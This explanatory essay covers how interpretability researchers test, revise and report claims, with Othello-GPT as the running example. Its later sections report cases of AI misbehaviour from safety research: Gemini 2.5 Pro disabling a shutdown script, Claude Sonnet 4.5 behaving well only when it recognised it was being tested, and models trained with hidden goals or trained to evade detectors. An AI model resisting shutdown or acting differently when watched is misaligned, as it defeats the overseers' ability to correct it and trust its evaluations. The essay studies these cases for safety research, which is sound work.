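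For the first step, researchers can use a compiled Tracr model, a small network trained on a task that requires a particular mechanism, or a "model organism", which is a language model deliberately trained to have a property such as a hidden goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 statement by the Google DeepMind team that Nanda leads, describes such an exercise by Marks and colleagues. One group gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it.

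If a method often misses mechanisms that are known to be there, its failure to find a mechanism in another network is only weak evidence against the claim that the mechanism exists.

A method that works on a known network may still fail on a real one. Compiled networks are unusually tidy, and Google DeepMind's team warns that toy models and constructed model organisms are so artificial that researchers could be studying quirks that don't generalise. Testing the method on a known network also wouldn't have revealed the mistake about Othello-GPT, because linear probes for black and white would have worked on a network built to store those colours linearly. But on a network built to store "mine" and "yours", the same probes would have had an error rate of around 23%, close to the rate on Othello-GPT. Researchers can therefore also use known networks to learn what a particular wrong assumption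 would look like in the data.

The second step applies to the choice of what to study as well as to technical settings. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat this choice as a hypothesis. A study may focus on single neurons when the computation is spread over many. In one brain region, for example, neuroscientists could still read information about a task from the population after excluding every neuron that was selective for it. If ablating one selective neuron has no effect, the mistake may be the assumption that a single neuron is the right unit to study.

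Nanda and colleagues followed much of this procedure when another of their predictions failed. If Othello-GPT uses the board to find legal moves, it should compute the board first. They compared the earliest layer from which their probes could read all 64 tiles correctly with the earliest layer from which they could read the right set of moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end.

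Their test assumed that the network needs the whole board, so they relaxed the criterion to 90% of the tiles, and then to only the tiles that make each legal move possible. The moves still often appeared before the required tiles. They also edited the board representation late in the game, which changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. So the network does use the board late in the game, but it seems to have another way of finding moves too. The probes were also less accurate late in the game, so some of the boards that seemed to appear late may have been present earlier in a form the probes couldn't read.

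Each changed version counts as another test when researchers correct for tests passed by chance. If the method works on known networks and the prediction still fails under every reasonable change, the claim itself is probably false.

### Which part of the claim failed

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim false | The failure persists when the assumptions change, and the method can detect the effect | Causal tracing shows which layer to edit |
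| Scope too wide | The claim holds for some models, inputs or kinds of ablation but not for others | Any language model that can rhyme chooses its rhymes at the newline |
| Account incomplete | The mechanism exists and matters, but something else contributes | Othello-GPT finds moves only by working out the board first |
| Label too strong | The component has an effect, but a weaker or more general one than its name implies | An attention head carries the operation "add", when it only helps the model with some prompts |
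| Test uninformative | The result was likely whether or not the claim was true | Ablating a head changes nothing, in a model where other heads compensate |

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* instead classifies failed claims by how they failed. Either a prediction was wrong, or the finding disappears under a better method, or what the claim describes can't be separated from other processing, as when a "bias circuit" turns out to be the same as the circuit for knowledge about gender.

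Mechanistic Validity's worked example is the claim that the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small is sufficient for the task. The paper calls this claim "disconfirmed" because the circuit's score falls when activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from single sentences instead of averages. "Scope too wide" seems a better verdict, because the circuit still does well with averages. Mechanistic Validity itself lists that result among the claims that remain valid, and Miller and colleagues, whose experiments it cites, argued that different ablations can test different hypotheses. A reader who saw only "disconfirmed" would probably reject more than the experiment refuted.

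### Revising a claim and rescuing it

Almost any claim can survive a failed test if its author is free to change the other assumptions. In 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed that such a change is legitimate only if it predicts something new that could turn out to be wrong, rather than just explaining away the failure.

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier made the same kind of revision twice. In 1846, he attributed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to an unknown planet and calculated its position, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he predicted. He later attributed an irregularity in Mercury's orbit to another unknown planet, but nobody could find it. In 1915, Einstein explained the irregularity with general relativity. Both of Le Verrier's revisions were legitimate even though the second was wrong, whereas adding that the missing planet was invisible would have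 been a rescue.

The switch from black and white to "mine" and "yours" was a legitimate revision because the editing experiment could have refuted it. The revision implied that pushing the activations in the "mine" direction would make the network treat an opponent's disc as the player's own. Someone could instead have defended a linear code for black and white by saying that the probes needed more training data, but unless they then trained the probes on more data, they would only have been rescuing the hypothesis from a failed test.

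The explanation of the late-game results is so far only partly a revision. Nanda and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT may have a simpler circuit for the end of the game, perhaps one that combines whether a tile is empty with whether the player's discs surround it. Alternatively, the early layers may make a rough guess that later layers refine using the board. Specifying the shortcut exactly would make the first idea testable. The early layers should then propose illegal moves to tiles that fit the shortcut. If they don't, that version of the shortcut is wrong.

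Mechanistic Validity treats a revised claim as a new claim, so support for the old claim does not automatically carry over. An earlier test supports the revised claim only if the revised claim could also have failed it.

### How strict the field should be

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone can use them to evaluate a model. Their best argument is that two explanations that fit the same data can lead to opposite practical conclusions. Suppose a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. If all the doctors in their data are men, the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from a profession, which may be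 an unacceptable bias. If it represents "male", the model is only expressing a gender that it got from elsewhere. Researchers would have to test sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs before they could conclude that the model is or isn't biased.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) draw a similar lesson from the networks that learned group multiplication in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. The first two explanations had both passed peer review, but someone deciding whether to trust a medical or financial system could not have told from either paper that its explanation was only partly right. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism, along with a record of the experiments and assumptions behind each claim. The record would help with Duhem's problem because, if an assumption proved false, readers could see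 which other claims depended on it.

Supporters of a looser approach reply that strict rules could discourage the work that produces good hypotheses. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that curiosity drives many important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Othello-GPT is a small example in their favour. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, his first account of the discovery, Nanda writes that the core results took about 20 hours.

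But he also wrote that he was confident in the main results and had probably made errors in the details. The work began informally, but the later paper made stronger claims and added stronger tests, using 1,000 new games, several baselines and a standard set of edits. The strict side accepts informal early work but objects to publishing a guess as a finding. Lan and colleagues think it is good for a new field to start in a free-form way, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Hu and colleagues don't expect one study to answer every question on their list. *High-level approaches to rigor in interpretability*, a post by a self-described sceptic, complains that much early work was "just-so stories", but adds that the field has improved.

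Others want to judge explanations by their use. Google DeepMind's team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and now measures its progress on "proxy tasks", which have an objective result and stand in for a goal researchers can't yet test, such as detecting deception in future models. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and says it learned little from better reconstruction scores about whether the method was useful. It learned more by testing a prediction that probes built on the autoencoders' features would generalise better to unfamiliar data. That prediction mostly turned out to be false.

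The team's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a simple experiment can test an interpretation without any analysis of the model's activations. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. The researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then always complied. A model trying to preserve itself might have kept resisting, so the experiment could have refuted the explanation that it was confused.

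Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares using a method without understanding why it works to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. Nobody knows when such a fix will stop working, which matters because future AI systems may differ a lot from the ones researchers can test now. Gao also thinks the strict tests should get stricter. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures anyone has come up with, so researchers use weaker ones. Harder tests make a researcher's results look less impressive, so Gao asks the field to reward rigour more.

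Gao cites as progress that his team can explain behaviours about as complex as the IOI task with around half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the IOI circuit has over two dozen whole attention heads. However, his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, which he accepts makes the comparison harder. A commenter on the post doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because answering every question about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it. Self-repair and heads that suppress the right answer make even approximate answers difficult.

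Google DeepMind's own team raises the strongest objection to judging by use. A lie detector that only detects when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Success on a proxy task supports the claim that a method works on similar tasks, but a wider claim needs either an explanation of why the method works or tests on very different cases. The two programmes recommend much the same thing for judging a single published claim. Google DeepMind's team counts testing a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, and Gao also wants tests that current explanations can fail. The programmes disagree mainly about how much partial understanding is worth.

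### What a mistake would cost

How much evidence a claim needs also depends on what happens if it is wrong. Wrongly concluding that a widely used model shows no sign of deception could do far more harm than mislabelling a neuron in GPT-2 small, which wastes some researchers' time.

Google DeepMind describes a case from Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. Interpretability researchers found a direction in activation space associated with this awareness, and when they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

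Duhem's problem applies to both figures. The 0% was evidence that the model was safe only if the model behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere, and that assumption was false. Treating the 8% as evidence of hidden misalignment assumes that subtracting the direction made the model less aware of being tested and didn't cause bad behaviour in some other way. The Google DeepMind team calls this a core difficulty of such experiments. One way to check is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size. If that also raises the rate to 8%, the result is not evidence of hidden misalignment.

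Whether to accept "no sign of deception" depends on the probability $p$ that the model is deceptive despite the result, and on the costs of the two possible errors. Let $L_a$ be the cost of wrongly accepting the claim and releasing a deceptive model, and $L_r$ the cost of wrongly rejecting it and holding back an honest one. Accepting has the lower expected cost if

$$p < \frac{L_r}{L_a + L_r}$$

If the two errors are equally costly, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly accepting is 99 times as costly, it is 1%.

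Suppose that, before any test, there is a 5% chance that the model is deceptive, and that the method raises a false alarm for 10% of honest models. These numbers are invented. If the method finds nothing, the remaining probability depends on how many deceptive models it catches:

| Share of deceptive models the method catches | Chance of deception after no alarm | Below the 1% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
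| 50% | 2.8% | no |
| 80% | 1.2% | no |
| 95% | 0.3% | yes |

The same clean result can therefore be good enough for one decision and not for another. A report of "no sign of deception" is of little use without an estimate of how often the method detects deception when it is present. Researchers can measure this detection rate on model organisms, which are deliberately trained to deceive, but these may be easier to catch than a model that became deceptive during ordinary training. If the real detection rate were 50% instead of 95%, the risk remaining after a clean result would be almost ten times as high.

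Wrongly rejecting the claim also delays a useful model, and the developer may respond by training the model until the warning sign disappears. Another commenter on Gao's post points out that using interpretability this way rewards models for hiding what the method looks for. If the warning was false, the developer may have ruined a working detector without fixing a real problem. The better response is to repeat the test with a different method before changing the model.

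*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is highly reliable, and recommends combining them. It warns against an "isolated demand for rigor", in this case rejecting behavioural tests for being fallible without holding interpretability to the same standard. The threshold for releasing a model should therefore apply to the combined evidence. A second method helps most if it catches the kinds of deception that the first misses.

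### A reporting template

A short report on a test is enough if it covers the claim, its scope, the tests that could have refuted it, the results, the rival interpretations that survive and the author's confidence. For a refuted claim, Mechanistic Validity also asks researchers to state the kind of failure and what remains valid. The example below applies this template to the two Othello-GPT studies.

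| Item | Black and white (2022) | "Mine" and "yours" (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The network stores the colour of each disc linearly | The network stores the owner of each disc linearly and uses this to choose legal moves |
| Scope | The eight-layer Othello-GPT trained on random legal games | The same network |
| Tests that could have refuted it | Linear probes at every layer, compared with a random network | Linear probes on 1,000 new games; edits to 1,000 positions; whether the board becomes readable before the moves |
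| Results | Errors of 20.4% to 23.1%, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% for the random network: refuted | 99.6% accuracy; 0.10 errors after edits, compared with 2.72 without; late in the game, the moves often come first |
| Surviving rivals | A non-linear code; a linear code for some other property of the discs | A separate circuit for the end of the game; rough early guesses that later layers refine using the board |
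| Confidence | High that linear probes can't read the colours; low about the reason | High that the code exists and affects the moves; low that it explains every move |
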